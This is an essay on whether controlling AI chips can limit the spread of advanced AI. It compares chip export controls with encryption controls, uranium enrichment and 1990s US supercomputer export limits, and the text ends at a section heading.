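# Hardware chokepoints and the spread of advanced AI

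## What a control on AI hardware is meant to do

A control on AI hardware is a rule that limits who may buy, own or use the processors used to build and run artificial intelligence. The best-known examples are export controls, laws that require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology can be exported to certain places or users, or for certain uses. The United States has used them to restrict sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of AI models. Compute is the computing power these chips supply, measured either in operations or in chips multiplied by time.

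The reasoning behind such rules is older than AI. When few can make the equipment a technology depends on, as with the plants that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, a government can hope to stop the technology from spreading by withholding that equipment. This approach has little effect when the technology runs on hardware anyone can buy. Advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their day, falls between these cases. It needs an enormous amount of hardware, but that hardware has partial substitutes and many other uses, and a customer can rent it from another continent. It is therefore unclear whether controlling chips can limit who has advanced AI, and the answer depends a good deal on what the chips are used for.

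### What goes into a model

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list four inputs to AI development. Data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Algorithms are both the code that sets the model's structure and the procedure by which it learns. Compute carries out that procedure. The fourth input is people with the rare skills to combine the other three, without whom a warehouse of chips produces little.

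Training is the computation that produces a model. The model is a network of simple units joined by connections, whose strengths are called weights. Developers feed it examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. When training ends, the weights contain what the model has learned and are stored in an ordinary file. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and most compute-intensive stage takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Later stages, which fit the model to particular tasks, take less compute and more human labour.

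In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI found that final training runs, which produce the released models, took a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments. A developer that wants to invent the next model, rather than repeat a known method, also needs chips for the attempts that fail.

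Inference means running a finished model to get answers or actions from it. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Serving millions of people takes far more, and they cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. The split was different at OpenAI, whose main business is building models. It spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI.

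A shortage of chips limits training more than use. A group with fifty good chips cannot train a leading model, but it may well be able to run one for a small number of users. The shortage can still affect the quality of the results, because many recent models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, and Bengio and colleagues report large gains on hard tasks when such models get more compute at the time of use. Someone with few chips may therefore get worse results from the same model than someone with many.

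### Why a file is harder to withhold than a machine

A chip can do only a limited number of operations a second, only one user can occupy it at a time, and whoever physically holds it can switch it off. A file, by contrast, costs almost nothing to copy, copying it leaves the original in place, and deleting it from one website doesn't remove copies elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm. The US government tried to restrict it in the 1970s but failed, because there was no object to seize once people knew the method.

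Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone may then download and run. These are called open-weight models. A hosting site can later take the weights down, which will put off casual users, but Bengio and colleagues call such releases irreversible because nobody can recall the copies already made. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model through a chatbot or an interface that other programs can call. They can then refuse a customer or add a safeguard later, but they keep this control only as long as the weights stay secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, though they also cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers.

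The remaining inputs are not much easier to restrict. Leading developers have become more secretive about their methods. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Yet employees who change jobs take their knowledge of these methods with them, and free societies rightly limit what a state may do to stop them.

Sastry and colleagues expect some rules on how people use finished models, which is how most product regulation works, but they doubt that these would be enough for the gravest risks. A single copy of a model runs on so little compute that a regulator would struggle to find every copy. The harm also need not grow with the scale of use, because a model has to design a new pathogen only once, after which people can share the design without the model. They are therefore interested in controlling inputs at an earlier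 stage, when the project is still large and its chips are in a few buildings.

### Three kinds of spread

Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more states, firms or people, whether they can build it or only use it. This covers three quite different events: more actors may become able to train the best current models, to train models as good as the best of a year or two ago, or to run a finished model that somebody else trained. People debating chip controls often switch from one of these to another.

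Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of the difference between training the best and training yesterday's best. Let an actor invest i dollars in training. At current hardware prices this buys b = h(i) operations. With current algorithms, b operations yield a model of performance p = a(b). Put together, p = a(h(i)). Chips get cheaper per operation and methods improve, so both functions rise over time, and two things follow:

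- A given performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that sorted a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy; in 2021 it cost $5.
- A given budget buys better performance each year, and this holds for the richest developer as well. This is the performance effect.

Both terms come from Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, who had applied them to data.

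Suppose a giant developer, a middling company and a private individual each have a fixed budget, and a certain capability appears once performance passes a certain level. The giant reaches it first. The capability spreads to the company and later to the individual as each becomes able to afford it, but by then the giant has moved well beyond it and still leads. In practice, budgets are not fixed, and the leaders have been raising theirs faster than anyone else. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

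Pilz and colleagues note that their model does not hold for tasks with a performance ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader has almost no room to improve while everyone else catches up.

How much this matters for a control depends on what a government fears. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer 2024 paper, distinguish relative from absolute capabilities. A government that wants its own AI to stay ahead of a rival's cares about relative capability, and can tolerate the rival having last year's model. If it instead fears a particular act, such as the design of a pathogen, it cares about absolute capability. Further progress by the leader does not reassure it, because the dangerous level keeps getting cheaper to reach.

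Someone with the weights and some chips, or an account with a company that has both, can run somebody else's finished model without paying to train one. This third kind of diffusion can be very quick. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI judged that any new frontier capability would probably be widely available in under a year, through open models that fit on a personal computer.

### Prevent, delay, see

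Governments can want three things from a control on hardware, and a rule that fails at one may do tolerably well at another.

The most ambitious aim is prevention, which means ensuring that a particular party never gets the capability. This is hard to achieve because a single leaked file may defeat the control, and the control has to keep working as the compute needed for any fixed capability falls.

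Delay is a more modest aim than prevention. The party still gains the capability, but later, and the control succeeds if the benefits of the delay outweigh the control's drawbacks. Pilz and colleagues argue that the largest developers will probably discover a dangerous capability first, and that society's ability to limit the harm then depends on how long the capability takes to reach malicious or careless users. If a new model can find flaws in software, for instance, its developer can use it to find and fix them before weaker models can find the same flaws. Delay helps less where attack is much easier than defence, as Pilz and colleagues fear it may be in biotechnology, because there may be no remedy to prepare. The chip export controls mainly aim to delay. Sastry and colleagues describe their purpose as slowing rivals' technological progress, above all in military matters.

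A government may also want to see who is doing what without refusing chips to anyone. Rules of this kind often use a threshold in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models above 10^25. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) noted in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that this threshold then covered three or four systems.

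Larger schemes would track the chips themselves. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments could be confident that nobody is secretly building something dangerous if they could account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips were being used for something harmless. They would have to track a lot of chips, since Epoch AI estimates the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that tracing also needs rules about what owners must report and penalties for those who do not.

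The aims of delaying access to chips and tracking where they go can conflict. A buyer who expects to be refused has a strong reason to hide the purchase, which makes the chips harder to track. A government that allows sales freely in return for reports can track chips better, but gives up some of the delay.

### Why compute looks like the right lever

Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties of compute. It is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in big data centres that can draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes. It is excludable, because a chip is a physical object and whoever holds it can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. Its supply chain is also concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips,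 using printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

The paper then scores the alternatives to compute on the same four properties. Compute rates high on all four. Data and algorithms rate low for detectability, and skilled people are hard to quantify. The finished model rates low for detectability and only medium for excludability, even though few organisations can produce a frontier model.

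The claim is that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs, not that governing it is easy or that a government ought to do it. The nineteen authors differ considerably over which policies they favour, and Heim and colleagues warn readers that several of them worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the subject. They also limit the case to general-purpose models that need a great deal of compute, since some specialised models with dangerous uses need far less. The four properties are now often repeated, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises policy proposals for relying on them and assuming, without demonstrating it, that the controls are technically feasible.

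### The argument in five premises

To get from "compute is the easiest input to govern" to "control of chips can limit who has advanced AI" takes a longer argument, and a more demanding one than Sastry and colleagues make. It has five premises:

1. Advanced AI needs large amounts of compute.
2. Ordinary hardware cannot supply it.
3. Few can make the special chips.
4. The makers and their governments can withhold the chips and their use.
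5. Those left without chips cannot get the capability another way.

The conclusion follows if all five are true. Any false one leaves a way around the control, though it may be slow or expensive.

Premise 4 contains two claims, one about withholding a chip and one about withholding its use. A government can withhold a chip by blocking its export or sale. To withhold its use, the government must also deal with remote access, in which people rent chips that stay in a data centre abroad. Premise 5 is the broadest, covering stolen or published weights, methods that need less compute, and buying answers from someone who has the chips.

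How far the premises must hold depends on the aim. Prevention requires all five to hold for as long as the danger lasts. Delay is possible despite exceptions, provided that getting around the control takes long enough. A government that only wants to see who is training large models can rely on a weaker version of premise 4, in which chip makers and owners must report but need not refuse anyone. It still has a problem if premise 5 is false, because a group running stolen weights on a few dozen chips would not appear in a count of large data centres.

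The answers may also depend on the kind of diffusion. Ordinary hardware might be unable to train the best model of the day but able to run a copy of it.

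## Technologies that need scarce hardware and technologies that run on common hardware

Whether a government can slow a technology by withholding equipment depends largely on how much hardware the technology needs and whether common hardware can do the job. A large website needs thousands of computers, but because they are ordinary computers, nobody could cut off its supply. A nuclear weapon needs only a small amount of enriched uranium or plutonium, but no common material can replace them.

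Scarce hardware is equipment or material that few can make and that nothing common can replace. Fungible hardware is hardware that people can replace with other hardware, repurpose, or use remotely without losing the function they need. Most equipment falls between the two.

### Three kinds of fungibility

Export-control specialists usually speak of "dual-use" goods, but the term covers different things. Acton notes in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that plutonium counts as dual-use because it has civilian and military applications, while a pressure gauge counts because non-nuclear industries also buy it. Here it is more useful to distinguish fungibility between devices, between uses and between places. This division is not established, but each kind of fungibility defeats a different kind of control.

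Hardware is fungible between devices when many ordinary machines can replace a special one, which defeats a rule that restricts only the special machine. If a government bans the export of computers above a certain speed, a buyer can link a hundred slower ones instead, as builders of clusters did in the 1990s. The government can lower the limit, but it will soon be trying to license consumer goods.

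Hardware is fungible between uses when the same machine can serve both harmless and feared purposes. Requiring buyers to declare a machine's purpose is then not enough, because a buyer who answers honestly can change the use later. Uranium enrichment plants, for example, make the fuel that most power reactors need, but the same technology can make material for a bomb. Components raise the same problem. Acton cites an estimate that about 110 states can make at least some of the components that nuclear facilities share with other industries. To prevent misuse, a government has to inspect the machines after the sale or refuse harmless buyers as well.

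*Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on military uses of AI, argues that AI systems contain no distinct hardware that a government could restrict without impeding ordinary computing. That is true of a processor in a drone, but it is too strong for the chips in large AI data centres, which are a recognisable product with few makers. Restricting those chips would still impede civilian AI, however, because the same chip can train a customer-service chatbot or a targeting system.

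Hardware is fungible between places when people can use machines somewhere else and receive only the result. Border controls on the hardware don't prevent this, because no machine crosses the border. For example, a customer can rent AI chips in a foreign data centre and receive the output as a file. Uranium enrichment is much less fungible in this way. A foreign plant can enrich uranium for a customer, but it then has to ship the product, and officials can weigh and stop the shipment.

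### Where some examples fall

| Example | How much hardware? | Can common hardware do the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Making highly enriched uranium | A dedicated plant, at least a few hundred million dollars to develop | No, though many states may be able to build the special machines themselves |
| Encrypting messages | One ordinary computer | Yes |
| Training a leading AI model | Tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips | Disputed |
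| Running a small open-weight model | One personal computer | Yes |

The two AI rows are far apart, which is one reason why people arguing about "controlling AI" often talk past each other. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar position by comparing AI with four older technologies. Nuclear technology has high barriers to entry and physical assets that a government can control, while encryption has neither. Vermeer thinks that nuclear governance could be a useful model for governing AI if it poses serious risks, requires substantial resources and depends on physical assets that somebody can monitor. He also warns that control of physical assets may fail if people can eventually create dangerous models on general-purpose hardware.

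### Encryption: a control with no machine to withhold

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. According to Vermeer, it had no meaningful commercial use before the 1970s, and the US Department of Defense made and used it more or less alone. Then academics funded by the US National Science Foundation invented public-key cryptography, which made strong encryption practical for many civilian purposes.

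The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, feared that cryptography research would leave it unable to read them. It tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding the research. It then turned to arms export rules, warning an engineers' association that a symposium on cryptography would violate them. The press portrayed this as harassment of scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the agency began to talk openly with universities, which came to accept a limited security review of their research.

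For roughly the next two decades, the government classed encryption products as munitions and required firms to pass a national security review before selling strong encryption abroad. Products above a set strength generally failed unless they had an exemption for key escrow, which reserves a decryption key for authorised requests. The early consensus ended as banks, online shops and health services began to need secure internet connections. In 1996 a report from the US National Academies concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. New legislation and court cases about free speech weakened the government's power to enforce the controls, and it removed most of them within a few years.

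Vermeer finds that the controls had mixed results. They very likely did limit the spread of strong encryption around the world, but motivated users could still get it, and these may have been the people who most worried the security agencies. There is also some evidence that US software firms lost customers to foreign competitors without such restrictions. The rules also weakened security in the United States, because they slowed the adoption of encryption there and led designers to build a weak "export-grade" option into technical standards. Vermeer links that practice to flaws discovered as late as 2023 in a radio standard that public safety organisations use.

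Any personal computer could run the software, so the government had no scarce machine to withhold and tried to restrict the software itself. It could control law-abiding companies this way, but not code that people had already copied. Vermeer expects governments to face similar trouble with open-source AI models. The parallel fits models that anybody can download and run, but it fits the training of a leading model poorly, because training one takes a large hardware installation that a government can look for.

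### Uranium enrichment: the standard case of scarce hardware

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use low-enriched uranium, and uranium with more than 20% uranium-235 is usually defined as highly enriched. Gas centrifuges, which separate the two isotopes, dominate the enrichment market.

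By Acton's count, only fourteen states operated uranium enrichment plants in about 2016, and fewer owned the designs. Plants in the United States and France used centrifuges from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium, which supplied them on terms that kept the operators from learning how the machines worked. States with advanced nuclear industries have chosen among three policies for such technology: develop it and deny it to others, develop it and sell it subject to inspection, or refrain from developing it and urge others to do the same. The United States has tried all three, at different times and for different technologies.

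Uranium also has a property that helps inspectors. Outside a reactor, nobody can create or destroy uranium-235, so in any enrichment plant:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear sites, measure these amounts and look for a gap. Instruments have errors and inspectors can only sample, so the result is a statistical level of confidence that nothing has gone missing. Although inspections do not physically stop anyone, Acton says they are meant to deter governments by threatening early exposure.

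Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that the hardware barrier to enrichment has largely gone, even though enrichment looks like the textbook success for hardware control. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had advised the US State Department, claims that nearly all states could now build the basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled imports.

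He traced the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, examined what the basic machine requires, and drew on once-secret American and British government studies of the same question. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he adds that his team spoke to the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He concludes from this evidence that technology was once a real barrier, but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

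About two thirds of the states managed alone, though counts differ slightly. Jenkins, citing the paper in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, writes that thirteen of the twenty succeeded without outside help. Nextgov, in the news report *Expert* (2014), counts fourteen countries that succeeded with minimal technical and human resources, out of 21 programmes.

Kemp argues that the requirements for making weapon material have stayed the same for half a century while the industrial skills of ordinary states have grown. Those skills eventually become sufficient, even if every supplier follows the rules. The machine still cannot be bought off the shelf, but it is no longer scarce because so many states could make it.

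States that start a centrifuge programme are probably more capable than those that never try, so a good record among twenty of them is weaker evidence about the rest. The claim of "nearly all" therefore rests more on Kemp's analysis of the machine itself and on the old government studies. Kemp also accepts that some governments would fail for internal reasons. Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have lacked the institutions to run a research programme, and in such places a shortage of foreign parts makes the problem worse.

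Kemp would keep the controls, which he thinks still restrict the better centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, as Nextgov reports. But he objects to relying on them. If almost any determined state can make the material for a bomb in a plant that is very hard to detect, safety depends on how many states want to. He would therefore put more effort into changing motives, by easing the threats that make governments want a weapon and building norms under which a leader who seeks one earns contempt instead of prestige.

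### Why so few states have built the bomb

Vermeer counts ten states that have ever built or acquired nuclear weapons, though dozens could have, and one of them, South Africa, gave its weapons up. President Kennedy had feared that there could be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, credits much of this restraint to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. Writing in response to Kemp, he counted only nine members known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining. All but Iraq and Syria had chosen, or been persuaded, to stop well short of a weapon.

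Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges independently but never built a bomb. Such cases are good evidence against the view that capability leads straight to weapons, but little evidence against Kemp's theory, which predicts them. Kemp argues that most capable states value their ties with the rest of the world, and often with the United States in particular, more than they would value an arsenal.

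A harder objection is that hardware was only part of the barrier, so removing that part changes less than Kemp supposes. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, bases this case on the network of A. Q. Khan, who stole centrifuge plans from Urenco for Pakistan's programme and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery argues that Khan on balance slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to the usual account that he sped it up. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they described a machine that Urenco had already given up. They also came without tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and cannot write down. Kemp himself estimates that Pakistan's design took six years to complete, against an average of two for states that developed simpler machines on their own.

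Buying abroad also exposed the buyers. The network's customers used the same parts, so those parts became a warning sign. American and British intelligence had thoroughly infiltrated the network before 2003, when the interception of a ship bound for Libya exposed it. The intelligence they gathered later helped with sabotage in Iran.

Montgomery's and Kemp's findings are largely compatible. Montgomery shows that a state gains little from stealing a machine it can't understand, and Kemp shows that a competent state doesn't need to steal one. North Korea is evidence against relying on controls alone, since it was a prime target of them and still built a nuclear weapon. Montgomery (2020), in *Double or Nothing*, says this took 20 to 25 years and regards it as what a determined state can manage given enough time. That would be a very good result for a policy meant to delay a weapon, though a poor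 one for a policy meant to prevent it.

### Are AI chips like uranium?

Writers on AI policy often compare AI to nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them liken chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a weapon's chain reaction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments handle advanced AI chips as they handle enriched uranium, because chips are physical, require a complex industry to produce, and can be tracked from owner to owner. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares training a model to enriching uranium, since both need an input that is hard to produce and happen at sites that outsiders can monitor.

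In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, said that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called it a "lousy analogy", as NDTV reported. Both men have a commercial interest in the question, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell to them.

A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. Uranium stays in the weapon, so a state that wants ten bombs needs ten times as much of it as for one. A chip, like a centrifuge, is a machine that makes the product people worry about and can then be used for other work. In this comparison, the counterpart of enriched uranium is the finished model, which is a file. Nuclear controls cover both the machines and the material. For AI, controls on the machines may hold for a while, but controls on the finished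 model are far weaker.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) make the fullest case against the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They argue that AI is far more general than nuclear technology, that it has no input as excludable as fissile material, and that its strategic value is a matter of degree. They conclude that a system modelled on nuclear non-proliferation would not work. These arguments do not all weaken the case for controlling compute to the same extent.

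Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most consequential use of the technology is a weapon. AI is more general, with uses in nearly every trade, most of them commercial and harmless. Horowitz and Kahn are right about this fungibility between uses. A government can still withhold chips, but keeping them from a rival's army also keeps them from the rival's hospitals, and the government has to decide whether that loss is worth it.

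Inspection is especially difficult for chips because they have so many uses. Uranium enrichment also has both civilian and military uses, but countries tolerate it because inspectors can compare the amount of uranium entering a plant with the amount leaving. Computation has no equivalent material to track. An inspector can count the chips in a building but can't tell by looking at a chip whether it spent last month training a weapons model or forecasting the weather. Proposals for international chip monitoring therefore need another way to verify how chips are used.

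*The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes a related criticism of Western policy. It argues that people began with the claim that compute is a bottleneck for frontier research and came to treat compute as a measure of how dangerous an AI system is as a weapon. The second claim does not follow from the first, since a large model may be harmless and a small one may be dangerous.

Horowitz and Kahn grant that compute is the closest thing to fissile material that AI has, and that a few firms dominate the supply of the best chips, but they give four reasons why this is not enough to exclude others from AI. Smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale. Those firms' dominance is temporary, because Chinese companies have every incentive to catch up. Slightly less advanced but still very useful chipmaking skills are already spreading. Better methods can also make up for fewer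 chips.

These objections are serious, but uranium doesn't meet the standard they set for chips either. If Kemp is right, competent states could no longer be kept from enriching uranium by the 1980s. Making a basic centrifuge is well within the reach of many countries, but nobody has yet shown that many could make a leading AI chip. Chips may well be the scarcer hardware today, judged only by who can build them. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) supports the comparison on the grounds that both technologies require finite physical inputs that few hold.

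Smuggling shows that a control leaks, but not how much. A leak that would supply a bomb may be trivial compared with the number of chips a leading developer uses. That a lead is temporary is also no objection for someone who only wants delay. Horowitz and Kahn themselves say that export controls give a country time before others catch up, but they reject the hope of keeping the technology from others permanently.

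Their most damaging point is the familiar one that trained models can be copied, and they add that companies have commercial reasons to spread them. Better chip controls cannot stop this. But the point applies only to models that already exist, and developers still need chips to train new ones.

Even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, so what matters is whether the state has one. Horowitz and Kahn say AI is more like the combustion engine, because better versions are worth more but no single threshold changes everything. They allow that a future superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, might create such a threshold by giving its owner a lasting lead, though they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

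If the value of AI comes by degrees, that seems to help hardware controls as much as it hurts them. A rival with half the chips is worse off than one with all of them, so a leaky control still achieves something, whereas one failure can undo the whole effort when value is all or nothing. The argument does weaken any policy that needs to keep a capability away from everyone for good. It also fits poorly with fears about absolute capability, since a model that can help design a pathogen has crossed a threshold, wherever that lies.

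Horowitz and Kahn suppose that open models slightly behind the best might suffice for most business, most crime and most core military work. If so, a government could keep the best chips away from a rival and still fail to limit anything important. Kemp made the same observation about centrifuges, where controls hold back high-performance machines but a basic one is enough. Whether older AI is enough depends on the task. It may not be when two states each want the better system. A state that wants to match the leader in AI has to keep up as the leader improves, whereas states enriching uranium only had to reach a fixed standard, because the basic centrifuge has been adequate since the 1960s.

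Horowitz and Kahn recommend standards and agreements like those for civil aviation or telecommunications, rather than nuclear-style control. Such arrangements manage technologies that are already widely available. The recommendation suits most uses of AI, but it is little help to a government worried about a capability that only two or three developers have so far.

Hatz is less concerned than either camp about how closely AI resembles nuclear technology. She finds that most uses of the comparison don't depend on the two being alike. People also study nuclear history for concepts and warnings, and to open ambitious proposals to discussion, and it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

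One of those warnings concerns motives. In the Baruch Plan, presented to the United Nations after the Second World War, the United States proposed international control of all dangerous nuclear activity. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both preferred fewer nuclear states. Even then, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, enforcement has required the IAEA, the treaty itself, decades of diplomacy and military conflict.

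According to Kemp, nuclear controls have worked as well as they have because most states that could build a bomb chose not to. The controls therefore mostly restrain a few holdouts. Almost no government or large company has chosen to forgo advanced AI, so chip controls have to work against customers who want the chips, can pay for them, and have signed no agreement to go without them.

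## Supercomputer export controls in the 1990s

The closest precedent for a control on AI chips is the United States' restriction of supercomputer exports from the 1980s into the 2000s. Its main purpose was to keep other countries from using the machines to design weapons and break codes. The restriction was fairly easy to enforce at first because only a few firms made supercomputers. Then ordinary computers became fast enough to do much of the same work, and the government spent a decade raising its speed limits to keep up.

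### From a list of names to a number

*Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, recounts that through the mid-1980s American firms needed permission to sell almost any computer to a communist country. This became impractical once factories around the world were making millions of personal computers. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on machines like the IBM PC-XT and concentrated on faster computers. The United States had agreed in 1984 to control supercomputer exports jointly with Japan, the other main maker, and for seven years the two governments did so by keeping a list of the ten or so fastest models.

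In 1991 officials replaced the list with a limit in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. An official formula calculated this figure from the speed of each processing element, the number of bits it handled at a time and, to a lesser extent, how fast data moved inside the machine. The result was the hardware's theoretical peak performance, regardless of the program it ran, so officials could rate machines of quite different design from their specifications alone. But the formula took little account of memory or the links between processors, so two computers with the same rating could perform very differently on the same job.

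The limit began at 195 MTOPS and rose to 1,500 in February 1994. In January 1996 the government began to vary it by destination. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes four tiers of countries:

- Tier 1 had 28 countries, including Japan, Canada and those of Western Europe. Exports to them needed no licence.
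- Tier 2 had 106, including South Korea, South Africa and those of Latin America. Exports needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3 had 50, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Military and weapons-related buyers needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS, and civilian buyers above 7,000.
- Tier 4 had seven, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea, and was under a virtual embargo.

The limits soon moved again. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, trace the later increases. For a civilian buyer in a country such as China, the limit changed as follows (from 1999 the dates are those of the announcements, and some changes took effect months later):

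| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The last limit is nearly a thousand times the first. It matched the rating of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips, whose launch reportedly prompted the change. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules, a firm would have needed a licence to send one to a Russian weapons laboratory.

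### A test for whether a control makes sense

The Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned the 1995 study to help them set the limit. Goodman and colleagues began with the conditions that would justify having one at all:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers, and nobody can solve them properly without such machines.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue those uses.
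3. The machines have features that allow governments to control them.

If either of the first two conditions fails, the control has no purpose. For example, a country that cannot manufacture a modern fighter aircraft gains little from a computer that can design one. If only the third fails, the control has a purpose but cannot achieve it.

Goodman and colleagues thought that all three had held during the Cold War. They knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly acquired and used a Western supercomputer, and they called the policy "effective beyond reasonable expectations". The Soviet Union did have to build its own. *High-Performance Computing*, an early-1990s paper by Goodman, Levin and other American and Russian specialists, reports that Soviet industry could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, when Western chips could hold over a million.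 Soviet users worked hard on mathematical models and software to make up for the weak machines, and the Russian authors considered this very successful for high-priority work. They were judging their own side's achievements, but if they were right, withholding the hardware hindered Soviet computing in general more than it hindered the projects that worried Washington most.

To turn the conditions into a number, the 1995 study introduced a lower bound of controllability. This is the performance that a country of concern can reach whatever the exporting governments do. Let U be the speed of the fastest computer too common to police, and F the speed of the fastest computer that such a country has already or can get outside the control. The lower bound L is whichever is higher:

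L = max(U, F)

Now take the important uses that need more than L, and let A be the lowest speed at which any of them becomes practical. A threshold T that stops all of these uses without attempting the impossible must satisfy:

L ≤ T < A

A threshold below L burdens domestic firms without stopping the trade. If the threshold is above A, the government permits the sale of machines that can do something it wanted to prevent, though it might accept this if the market for them were large and few uses were at stake. If no important use needs performance above L, no threshold is worth having.

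L rises over time as ordinary computers improve. The speed needed for a given use falls slowly as programmers find better methods, and never rises unless the problem gets bigger. Export controls will therefore eventually stop being able to restrict any fixed use. New uses that need more speed may take its place, but this is not guaranteed.

### The figures for 1995

Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They found one group of important uses above it that started at about 7,000 MTOPS, mostly in military research and development. Another group started at about 10,000 and consisted of military operations, such as battlefield surveillance, defence against anti-ship missiles, and weather forecasts precise enough to plan around. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore have satisfied the test.

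It would not have done so for long. The authors expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, putting the research uses that started at 7,000 beyond control. They expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, well above the point where the operational uses began. They suspected that uncontrollable machines could already handle most military uses of fast computing, or would be able to by 2000, but they had only about three months for the work and did not survey every use.

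GAO summarised the study as finding that control below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive and increasingly ineffective. The government set exactly that limit for civilian buyers in tier 3. The lower bound would soon reach roughly 7,000, which was also where the first important uses began, so there was almost no room to set a limit between them. The limit of 2,000 for military buyers makes less sense, because the study had already judged machines twice as fast to be uncontrollable. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen that limit.

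A 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer), found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Fast computers had many military uses, but it was becoming hard to find a use that was extremely important, that a country of concern was likely to pursue effectively, and that would be badly hampered without a computer fast enough for its export to be controlled.

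### How ordinary computers raised the lower bound

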